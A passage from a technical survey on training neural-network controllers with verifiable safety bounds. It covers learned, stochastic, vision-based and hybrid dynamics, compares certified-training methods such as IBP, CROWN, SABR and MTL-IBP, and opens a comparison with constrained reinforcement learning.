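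## What if the dynamics are learned, random or discontinuous?

Almost every bound so far relies on a differentiable model that a verifier can pass a set through. The basic method also assumes that this model describes the real system and that disturbances stay within known limits. Real systems can violate each of these assumptions. A thermostat switches abruptly between heating and cooling, a learned model makes errors, random noise may have no upper limit, and a camera provides an image instead of a state.

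### Programs that branch

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) trains networks inside code with if-statements. In one example, a network takes an input $x$ between −5 and 5 and outputs $y$. If $y \le 1$, the program sets $z = x + 10$, and otherwise it sets $z = x - 5$. The program is safe if $z \le 1$. The first branch gives $z$ between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and the second gives $z$ between −10 and 0, which is always safe. The network must therefore learn to output more than 1 for every input.

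Suppose interval bounds place $y$ in $[-2, 2]$, so either branch is possible. A standard verifier merges the two results into one interval, $z \in [-10, 15]$. This interval is sound, but neither endpoint depends on the network's weights, so the gradient is zero. The bound stays the same until the whole range of $y$ lies above 1, when it jumps.

Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) keeps the branches separate and gives each one a probability equal to its share of the interval. Within $[-2, 2]$, the values in $[-2, 1]$ lead to the first branch, so the probabilities are $3/4$ and $1/4$. Unlike the merged bound, these probabilities change smoothly with the weights. They are used only for training, and the real program may take the branches in quite different proportions.

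Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of a path $\tau$ through the program and $U_\theta(\tau)$ a measure of how unsafe its bounds are. The loss and its gradient are

$$C(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, U_\theta(\tau), \qquad \nabla C = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla U_\theta(\tau) + \sum_\tau U_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla p_\theta(\tau).$$

This is the product rule. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, both sums are averages over paths:

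$$\nabla C = \mathbb E\big[\nabla U_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb E\big[U_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term makes each path safer, and the second makes unsafe paths less likely. Because both are averages, the program can estimate them from a sample of paths. Sampling is necessary because a thermostat with two branches per step has about a million paths after 20 steps.

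In the example, Yang and Chaudhuri's measure gives the first path a score of 5 (its distance of 4 from the safe region, plus 1) and the second a score of 0, so the loss is $0.75 \times 5 = 3.75$. The first gradient term is zero because the weights do not affect $z$ within a branch, so the whole gradient comes from the second term. Raising every output by $s$ lowers the unsafe path's probability to $(3 - s)/4$, so the loss falls by 1.25 per unit of $s$ until the whole range is above 1.

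The optimizer can also lower this loss by widening the range. Raising only the upper end, from 2 to 298, would reduce the unsafe branch's share to 1% and the loss to 0.05, but the lowest outputs would be as unsafe as before.

### DSE against DiffAI

DiffAI, the system for certified training of classifiers, does not handle general if-statements. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore built an extension, DiffAI+, which merges branches as described above and splits the initial set into 100 pieces. After training, a separate sound check divided the initial set into 10,000 boxes and bounded a run from each. The table gives the share of these runs that it proved safe:

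| Task | Training examples | DiffAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 20 steps | 200 | 28% | 99% |
| | 10,000 | 80% | 99% |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision, 15 steps | 150 | 22% | 99% |
| | 7,500 | 27% | 100% |
| Two vehicles on a racetrack, 20 steps | 200 | 0% | 66% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 99% |

On the racetrack, the examples came from a planner that avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so no number of them could have taught the networks to keep the vehicles apart. With DSE, the networks learned this from the safety loss, and with 10,000 examples their test error was the same as with DiffAI+. DSE's advantage seems to come from how it handles branches, since both methods reached 100% on a small test program where training only had to improve the calculation inside one branch.

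If $C(\theta)$ is zero, the program is provably safe. But DSE estimates it from 50 sampled paths per starting set, so a path with a probability of 0.1% has a 95% chance of being missed. This happened in another test program, where training settled at a measured loss of zero but the sound check proved only 70% to 78% of the runs safe.

Tighter bounds can also make DSE worse. If the bounds place $y$ in $[-2, 0]$, the unsafe branch has a probability of 1, and a small change in the weights leaves it at 1, so there is no gradient to push the program into the other branch. When Yang and Chaudhuri narrowed the thermostat's starting temperatures from a range of 4 degrees to 0.1, DSE trained on 200 examples reached 33%, no better than training without a safety loss. Loose bounds sometimes helped. In one test program, every actual output of the untrained network led to the unsafe branch, and DSE could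 learn only because the interval bounds extended past the branch point.

### Allowing for errors in a learned model

A proof about a learned model $\hat f$ covers the real system only if it allows for the model's errors, as CAROL does by widening its boxes. If the model is never wrong by more than $e$ per coordinate in one step, each box must satisfy

$$\hat R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, \hat f(x, \pi_\theta(x)) + d \;:\; x \in \hat R_t,\; |d_i| \le e \,\}.$$

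Shen and Chou leave this allowance out. How much it grows depends on the closed loop. The accumulated allowance never exceeds $2e$ if the loop halves deviations at every step, but it reaches $113e$ after ten steps if the loop increases them by 50% each time.

The harder problem is finding $e$. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets the allowance by ranking past errors, as in the earlier test on camera positions. Its method, ReCORS, runs the controller on the real system 1,000 times and records the errors in the model's state predictions. To cover a new run from the same distribution with 90% probability at a single time step, it uses the 901st smallest error at that step as the allowance. This works even if the dynamics are random. Because ReCORS calibrates each step's prediction directly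 from the starting state, it adds one allowance per step instead of compounding the allowances over time.

A safety guarantee requires the error at every step of a run to stay within its allowance. The simplest solution is to divide the 10% chance of failure among the steps. For 50 steps this leaves 0.2% each, so each step's allowance is the 999th smallest of its 1,000 errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite allowance. ReCORS can also calibrate the largest weighted error over the whole run, but in most experiments the two approaches gave almost the same result.

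Ranking the errors gives no useful gradient, so during training a second network predicts the allowances. Its loss penalizes large boxes and a smoothed count of the states that fall outside them. The safety loss takes the worst violation over the widened boxes. As printed, it also includes a term that rewards the controller if safety gets worse between the first step and the last. The text describes the opposite, so this is probably a sign error.

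The final guarantee combines calibration with a check of $N$ new starting states. If the verifier proves a fraction $\hat p$ of them safe, the probability of a safe run is at least

$$\left(\hat p - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N} \ln \tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1 - \alpha)(1 - \delta).$$

With the values in the experiments ($N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$), this is at most 83%, even if every start passes. The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds at each starting state, while standard calibration guarantees it only on average over starting states. With only the average guarantee, 0.1 must be subtracted from the proved fraction instead of multiplying the fraction by 0.9, which gives a noticeably lower result when few starts pass. On a cart that balances a pole, ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds).

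Reachset conformance uses the same kind of data differently. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, add uncertainty sets to a model's starting state and inputs and look for the smallest sets for which the model's reachable set contains every recorded measurement. Any safety proof for the model would transfer to the real system if the reachable set contained everything the system could do, but Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of measurements can't establish this in general. Conformance therefore covers all the recorded behavior but gives no probability that the next run will stay inside the reachable set. Conformal calibration gives a probability but allows some runs to fall outside. The safety proof also has to use the same reachability algorithm as the identification step, or a looser one, because a tighter algorithm might exclude some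 of the measurements.

Both approaches need varied data. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) describes a test on a one-tenth-scale car. Error sets estimated from a single run were too optimistic, so the final estimate pooled three runs. Changing the controller also causes a problem because a new controller visits new states. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) reduces this problem by calibrating a quantity that the new controller can affect only through the model's error.

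### Noise without a limit

Some models treat disturbances as continuous random noise:

$$dx = f(x, u)\, dt + g(x)\, dW.$$

Here $f$ is the average motion, $W$ is Brownian motion (the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps) and $g$ sets the strength of the noise. Brownian motion has no upper limit, so in general no finite box contains every state the system could reach. Kong and colleagues instead bound a certificate $V$, a function of the state that must satisfy four conditions:

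- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 on the initial set.
- $V$ is at least $\beta$ on the unsafe set.
- Outside the goal and unsafe sets, $V$ decreases on average.

Suppose the system reaches the unsafe set before the goal with probability $q$. The average value of $V$ is then at least $q\beta$. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and can only fall on average, $q$ is at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 20$, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%.

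In one dimension, the average rate of change of $V$ is $fV' + \tfrac12 g^2 V''$. For example, if $dx = -x\,dt + 0.5x\,dW$ and $V = x^2$, the rate is $-2x^2 + 0.25x^2 = -1.75x^2$, which is negative outside the goal region $|x| \le 0.1$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, $V$ is at most 1 at the start. It is at least 25 in the unsafe region $|x| \ge 5$, so the probability of success is at least $1 - 1/25$, or 96%. Because the formula uses the second derivative of $V$, $V$ cannot be a ReLU network, so Kong and colleagues use smooth activations.

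Their loss sums the worst-case violations over cells, using IBP to bound $V$ and its rate of change. In the example, IBP bounds the two terms of the rate separately, so on the cell $[1, 4]$ it gives an upper bound of $-2 + 4 = 2$, although the true maximum is −1.75. Splitting the cell into $[1, 2]$ and $[2, 4]$ lowers the bounds to −1 and −4, which removes the violation. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbors that satisfy a condition by a wide margin.

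A loss of zero proves the chosen success probability for the model with its noise. The controller affects only the rate of change, so it learns from that part of the loss while the certificate learns from all four. Kong and colleagues trained both together for four systems, each with a guaranteed success probability of 95%:

| System | State variables | Cells | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
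| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |

All the simulated runs succeeded. The method's five-dimensional limit comes from an easier problem, where the system was fixed and only the certificate had to be trained. That took nearly 32 hours and used 342,208 cells.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples and adjust only the certificate's last layer. In ten dimensions, a million samples took 94 seconds. The result guarantees, with very high confidence, that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the domain's volume. However, a ten-dimensional box of that volume can be 41% as wide as the domain in every direction. The success probability is guaranteed only if the conditions hold throughout the domain, so this method doesn't prove that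 the system is safe.

### Controllers that see through a camera

ReCORS assumes the controller can observe the state perfectly. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, drops this assumption but requires known dynamics. The unknown part is the function from a vehicle's state to its camera image, which depends on lighting, road texture and much else.

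To fill this gap, the method trains an image generator $g(s, z)$, which takes a state $s$ and ten numbers $z$ that represent visual variation, and outputs an image. The proof assumes that every real image is within $\epsilon$ of some image the generator can produce for the same state. The verifier bounds the controller's commands over all values of $z$ and all changes of up to $\epsilon$ to the generated image, and passes those bounds through the dynamics. The bounds are looser than they need to be because the verifier allows $z$ to change completely from one step to the next, as if day could become night between two frames.

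If $\underline d$ and $\overline d$ are the bounds on the vehicle's signed distance from the lane center over $K$ steps, the safety loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|\overline d| + |\underline d|}{K - 1}.$$

Training combines this with imitation of the anchor controller, gradually lengthens the horizon, and returns more often to the starts with the worst bounds. The loss favors narrow bounds near the center, but it only roughly indicates whether a proof will succeed. For example, bounds of $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $[0.4, 0.6]$ give the same loss, but with a lane limit of 0.55 the first pass and the second fail.

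"Semi-probabilistic" means the guarantee is probabilistic over starting states but covers the worst case over visual conditions. The verifier checks a random sample of starts and subtracts the same margin for sampling error as ReCORS. For example, if 1,900 of 2,000 starts pass, then at least 92% of all starts are safe, with 95% confidence. Such a guarantee is much easier to obtain than a proof for the whole initial set, but it allows a small region of unsafe starts.

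The researchers tested the method on a taxiing aircraft in the X-Plane simulator, lane following in the CARLA driving simulator, and a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The trained controllers earned about as much reward as those from reinforcement learning, and their guaranteed probabilities of safety were significantly higher than those of three other methods, including VSRL. However, the images were grayscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, the researchers adapted the generator using just 400 labeled images. A finite set of images can show that a proposed $\epsilon$ is too small but not that it is large enough, because the assumption covers every image the camera might take.

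### What remains hard about contact

Walking robots and bouncing balls are hybrid systems, which move continuously until they hit a surface and then change velocity almost instantly. Suppose two balls fall from 1 meter and 1.1 meters and keep 80% of their speed when they bounce. After 0.46 seconds, the ball dropped from 1 meter has bounced and is rising at 3.5 meters per second, while the other is still falling at 4.5 meters per second. A single interval that contains both velocities must also contain every value between them, including zero, although neither ball has a velocity near zero.

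In *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026) extended immrax to a simplified two-legged walker. The three difficulties they identify are enclosing the range of impact times, passing a set through the change of velocity, and keeping the set from growing at each impact. Their program follows the set until all of it has passed through the ground, collects every state in which impact could have occurred, and applies the impact to those states. If the results fit inside the initial set, the walker can repeat the step forever without leaving the bounds. Because the calculation is differentiable, they also used it to design a tracking controller that maximizes this safe set.

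The method requires every state in the set to hit the ground while moving downward. It does not cover cases where a foot might either touch an obstacle or just miss it. The verifier would have to follow both possibilities, and the number of paths can double with each uncertain contact. DSE avoids this growth by sampling paths, but then a loss of zero no longer proves safety.

Random impacts add another complication because they happen when the state reaches a surface. Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, point out that earlier certificates assumed that jumps happen spontaneously, on a schedule or when the controller chooses. Their certificate must decrease on average during motion and must not increase on average at an impact. They also have to rule out infinitely many impacts in a finite time, which occur when an ideal ball loses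 a fixed share of its speed at each bounce. They therefore assume that every impact sends the system away from the surface by some minimum amount, which excludes a ball that comes to rest. In a ball-dribbling task, a safety filter based on the certificate reduced collisions from 68 to zero in 200 episodes. They computed the certificate by linear programming and then checked it separately, rather than training on a bound.

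Models of contact are also hard to calibrate. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) tested a robot arm hitting a wooden board and fitted separate uncertainty sets for its motion and for the moment of contact. A model fitted to ten impacts at 0.1 and 0.2 meters per second captured every measurement at three speeds in between. The model failed at 0.25 meters per second, where the force tilted the robot's mounting. Adding one run at that speed fixed the problem but widened the model's allowance for error in the measured force from ±154 to ±240 newtons, in a task with an example safety limit of 300 newtons.

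## Why do loose bounds lower task performance?

A wide allowance for error, like the one for the robot arm's contact force, restricts what a controller can do to complete its task. A loose bound has the same effect even if the model is perfect. But safety itself requires giving up some performance, and some is lost because training fails to find the best controller, so it helps to separate these losses from those caused by wide allowances and loose bounds.

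### Three separate costs

Suppose a vehicle has to pass an obstacle, and planning to pass at clearance $h$ adds a detour penalty of $h^2$. With no uncertainty, it could pass at $h = 0$ with no penalty. Disturbances can push it up to 0.2 off its planned path, so a safe plan has a penalty of at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the verifier's bound on the drift is 0.5, a plan that it can prove safe has a penalty of at least $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The extra 0.21 adds no safety, because the vehicle never drifts more than 0.2. Training may also miss the lowest-penalty plan that the verifier can prove safe. If it stops at $h = 0.6$, the penalty is 0.36, and the last 0.11 comes from poor optimization.

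In general, let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the lowest task cost of any controller, $J_{\text{safe}}$ the lowest cost with $V \le 0$, and $J_{\text{proved}}$ the lowest cost with $\bar V \le 0$. If training produces a controller that passes verification at cost $J_{\text{trained}}$, then

$$J_{\text{trained}} - J_{\text{free}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{free}})}_{\text{worst-case safety}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{proved}} - J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{relaxation gap}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{trained}} - J_{\text{proved}})}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

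None of these terms can be negative. A bound that is tighter for every controller can only lower the middle term, but it may make the loss harder to minimize and so raise the last term.

Nobody can compute $J_{\text{safe}}$ or $J_{\text{proved}}$ for a realistic network, but image classifiers give a rough idea of the sizes involved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained a certifiable "student" network to imitate a "teacher" that had learned to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of unmodified images correctly and withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.4%, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student classified 79.2% correctly and withstood the attacks on 68.4%, and the verifier proved robustness for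 65.1%. Making the network provable therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points, and by 19.9 points when the radius was 8/255. The teacher's accuracy already included the loss from learning to resist attacks, so most of this further loss probably comes from the relaxation gap and the optimization. Some of it may still come from real robustness, since the attacks can miss failures.

### How a controller shrinks its own bound

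Training changes both the controller and its bound. Suppose the vehicle's sideways position is initially uncertain by 0.35 and steering removes 0.15, leaving a true drift of 0.2. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between position and steering, so it adds the two numbers and gets 0.5. This is the same error that can reverse the gradient. A controller that doesn't steer at all has a bound of 0.35, and the lowest loss among its provable plans is 0.12 instead of 0.25. Training would therefore move toward that controller, even though the real vehicle would drift by 0.35 instead of 0.2.

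Loose bounds favor flat controllers, whose commands barely depend on the state. They can also favor slow ones. If a vehicle's heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians, each 1-unit step adds about 0.1 units to its sideways uncertainty, and a step half as long adds half as much. A slower controller is therefore easier to verify over a fixed number of steps, mainly because the vehicle covers less ground. The set-based quadrotor's slower flight is consistent with this.

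Shrinking the bound is harmless if the controller's behavior stays the same. Suppose a network computes $\max(0, x)$ in two separate neurons, then subtracts four times one from five times the other. The output is still $\max(0, x)$, but for $x \in [-1, 1]$ its interval bound is $[-4, 5]$. A network that uses one neuron with a weight of 1 computes the same function with a bound of $[0, 1]$. The clearest example in control is Chaudhury and colleagues' pair of vehicle controllers, which follow nearly identical paths but have very different bounds. A controller can also lose reactions that the task doesn't need, such as small steering corrections on an empty road, without harm.

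With an exact bound, worst-case training produced cruise controllers that were more reactive than the conventional linear quadratic regulator. Wang and colleagues trained linear controllers on a linear model, for which the verifier can compute the reachable set at each control update exactly. The two controllers they report lower the acceleration by 2.4 and 3.0 for each extra unit of speed, compared with 0.68 for the regulator. This is one simple system, and the regulator optimizes a different objective, but a loose bound would have pushed the controllers to be less reactive.

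### The tightness puzzle

For classifiers, the tightest computationally feasible bound is often not the best one to train on, despite what the preceding arguments suggest. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound at a radius of 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinary network by plotting the number of images it certified against the radius and taking the area under the curve.

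| Bound used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with no switch to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines (as in Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals, the loosest bound, gave the best result. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, and Jovanović and colleagues prove that it could not have done worse with a perfect optimizer, so the difference must come from the optimization. The size of the difference depends partly on the final check, because they certified each network with the bound used to train it. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) checked all their networks with one complete verifier. Intervals still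 beat CROWN, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the lead was only one point (37.7% to 36.7%).

When Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 73.4% with 2 and 13.4% with 5, so looseness alone does not help. They attribute the problems of training with tight bounds to their discontinuity and sensitivity.

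CROWN's bounds change discontinuously when the program switches a neuron's lower line. For the output $\max(0, x + w) + 1$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$ and a single weight $w$, CROWN's lower bound equals $w$ for $w$ between 0 and 1, and 1 for $w$ between $-1$ and 0. An optimizer minimizing this bound moves $w$ down from 0.5 toward 0, and then the bound jumps to 1. Interval bounds and parallel-line bounds do not jump in this way.

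Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance $\delta$ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and parallel-line bounds contain the ratio $b/(b-a)$ at every unstable neuron, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$. For a network with two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000, though real networks may stay far below it. High-degree functions can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

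Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps by comparing versions of their widened intervals that had roughly the same tightness but different numbers of jumps. With a widening of 1, certified accuracy fell from 81.8% with the fewest jumps to 57.0% with the most.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima are the problem, smoothing them out should let tight bounds win. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at one set of weights with its average over random nearby weights:

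$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big].$$

Smoothing turns a sudden step in $L$ into a slope in $L_\sigma$ and fills in narrow dips. The dips remain if $\sigma$ is too small, but too large a value erases the minimum that training should find.

One of their two methods estimates the smoothed gradient without differentiating the bound. It adds random changes to the weights, subtracts the same changes, and compares the losses. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies were:

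| | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, radius 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| CROWN, radius 2/255 | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Intervals, radius 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| CROWN, radius 8/255 | 23.0% | 22.2% |

Smoothing reversed the order of the two bounds at both radii, but at the larger radius ordinary training with interval bounds was still the best of the four methods. The smoothed runs were also at a disadvantage because they estimated gradients by comparing losses in 128 random directions, which gives only a rough estimate for a network with far more weights than that.

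The other method averages ordinary gradients at two nearby points, which only doubles the computation. On a network with 1.25 million weights, it certified 59.3% at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP, a leading interval-based method. The theory doesn't fully explain this result, since averaging the gradients on either side of a jump still doesn't account for the jump. Computing CROWN bounds during training still took too much computation for the standard benchmark network, which has about 17 million weights.

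### What a provable network can express

Better optimization cannot remove the relaxation gap entirely, because for some functions no network makes a fast-to-compute bound exact. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets of just three points on a line, no ReLU network can classify the points so that interval arithmetic can prove every true property of the classification. Networks with a single hidden layer face stricter limits.

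Interval bounds are loose for a function that rises and then falls, because such a function has to subtract one neuron from another. The tent-shaped function $\max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1)$ is at least 0.5 everywhere on $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $0.5 - 1 + 0 = -0.5$, which is too loose to show that the function is positive.

Linear bounds can also be loose. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, is inexact for every finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. A controller needs this function if, for instance, it brakes as hard as the more urgent of two obstacles requires. The obvious network computes $y + \max(0, x - y)$. If both numbers lie in $[0, 1]$, the relaxation's upper bound is $(x + y + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5,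 although the larger number never exceeds 1.

These results rule out exact bounds but still allow good ones. Jovanović and colleagues cite an earlier proof that interval-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, though the network may have to be very large. Splitting the input region also tightens the bounds. Cutting the square above into quarters lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1.25, and further cuts bring it as close to 1 as needed.

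### SABR, MTL-IBP and their latest results

The most successful interval-based methods reduce the pessimism by giving up soundness during training. SABR searches for a damaging change to the image and passes a small box around that point through the network, instead of the full box of radius $\epsilon$. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes its loss with the loss on an attacked image:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}.$$

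For a controller, this would mean mixing the upper bound $\bar V$ with the sampled lower bound $\underline V$. A low loss is then no longer a proof, so a sound verifier has to check the finished network. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack term with a penalty for differing from the teacher's output. On Tiny ImageNet, they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As $\alpha$ fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training therefore needs some interval loss, but a small amount is enough to keep a network provable.

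The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for settings that favor certified accuracy. The first four rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which tuned each method automatically. The last row comes from Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
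| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Tuning matters about as much as the choice among the newer methods. A 2025 benchmark measured 27.7% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. AD-CERT beat that result, but MTL-IBP is ahead again with better tuning. All the numbers in the first four rows are somewhat inflated because the tuning used the test images, as is common in this field. Tuning on separate images gave worse results.

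At 8/255, the newer methods have barely improved on plain IBP's certified accuracy. The robustness requirement alone does not fully explain this plateau, because a different architecture does better at the same radius. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, which limits how fast its outputs can change, reached 54.8% ordinary and 40.4% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is more than four points above that of the best ReLU network in the table.

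The tuning results also agree with the smoothing experiments. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP did best at 2/255 when it kept a substantial share of the CROWN bound to the end of training, but at 8/255 it did best when it switched almost entirely to interval bounds. Tight bounds seem to help when the input set is small.

### Does the puzzle carry over to closed loops?

Nobody appears to have trained the same neural controller on interval bounds and on CROWN bounds and compared the results under one final verifier. There is reason to expect a different outcome, because training cannot change the dynamics to tighten the interval bounds, and a reversed gradient is worse for training than a rough loss surface.

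The trouble with tight bounds probably carries over from classifiers to controllers. Controllers have the same kind of unstable neurons, and a 50-step loop passes through them 50 times, so jumps and high-degree ratios have more chances to accumulate. Shen and Chou's engine may happen to avoid some of the jumps because it uses parallel lines.

The closest thing to a test is Wang and colleagues' comparison of tighter and looser reachable sets on their oscillator. Training took about 40 updates of 115 seconds each with the tighter sets and about 55 updates of 86 seconds each with the looser ones. The tighter sets gave better updates, but the total time was almost the same (77 and 79 minutes). The controller was tiny, so this is weak evidence about larger networks. The estimated gradients may also have hidden any disadvantage of training with tighter sets, because the estimation procedure is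 nearly the one that Balauca and colleagues use to smooth a loss.

Linear bounds can train useful controllers when the boxes are small. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li et al., 2024) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step until the system comes to rest at its target. The loss adds CROWN-style bounds on the violation of this condition, over boxes that cover the whole region of interest, to the worst violation that an attack finds in each box, much like MTL-IBP. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box it could not verify, along the dimension that lowers the loss most.

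On a two-dimensional quadrotor with full knowledge of its state, final verification took 49 seconds for a controller trained on bounds and 1.1 hours for one trained on counterexamples, and the region with a stability proof was 16 times as large with bounds. When the controller had to estimate the state from sensor outputs, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times as large. So training on bounds doesn't have to weaken the guarantee or make the controller more conservative. But the stability condition covers only one time step, so error doesn't build up as it would over a long horizon, and the comparison doesn't include interval bounds.

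Training could also lower the bound by shrinking the region the guarantee covers, instead of by flattening the controller so that it does less. Shi and colleagues apply their conditions only where the Lyapunov function is below a threshold, so training could satisfy them by making the function large almost everywhere, leaving almost no region to verify. To prevent this, they added a loss term that rewards a large region.

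### Adjusting the trade-off

The penalty weight is the simplest setting to adjust. In the obstacle example, the loss $h^2 + \lambda \max(0, 0.5 - h)$ is lowest at $h = \lambda/2$ for weights up to 1. A weight of 0.4 gives a clearance of 0.2, which is safe but fails verification. A weight of 1 gives a clearance of 0.5, where the penalty is zero, so raising the weight further changes nothing. A penalty on the width of the reachable set has no such limit, so raising its weight can keep making the controller flatter long after the proof succeeds.

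A single weight shows only one point of the trade-off, so *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues for comparing methods by their Pareto fronts. A Pareto front contains the settings for which no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Finding each front took 300 training runs per method and benchmark. Work on controllers often reports results for only one weight, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor task score comes from the method or the setting.

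The radius schedule mainly affects the optimization. For IBP, the best settings spent longer on the ordinary loss and raised the radius more slowly than earlier work had. Training at a larger radius than the one being certified can improve certified accuracy, but for a controller it means giving up task performance to tolerate disturbances that the specification doesn't include.

Tighter bounds reduce the relaxation gap. If the verifier could lower its bound on the vehicle's drift from 0.5 to 0.3, the lowest objective value of any provable plan would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. Whether training finds that plan depends on how rough the loss is with the tighter bounds. Splitting boxes into smaller ones can reduce both the gap and the roughness, because more neurons stay entirely on or off within a smaller box. For those neurons, linear bounds are exact and have no lines to switch between. However,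 the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Using several controllers can reduce even the performance loss that worst-case safety would require with a perfect verifier. If the vehicle can detect which half of the initial set it is starting from, each controller only has to handle half the initial uncertainty. In the best case, this halves the true drift to 0.1 and reduces the task cost of a safe plan from 0.04 to 0.01. It doesn't help with uncertainty that the vehicle cannot observe, such as a future gust of wind.

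## How does it compare with penalty-based safe reinforcement learning?

Methods that use no verifier also face a trade-off between performance and safety. Penalty-based safe reinforcement learning, which penalizes violations in sampled runs, works on larger problems and requires much less information about the system than computing a bound does. However, it controls an average over runs rather than the worst case.

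### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, a controller observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may be partly random. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c$, such as 1 for every step in which a robot touches a hazard, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

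where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The standard Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \lambda\,(J_C(\theta) - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost of the latest runs and $K_I$ is a step size. CAROL's multiplier follows the same rule but uses a loss computed from bounds instead of $\hat J_C$.

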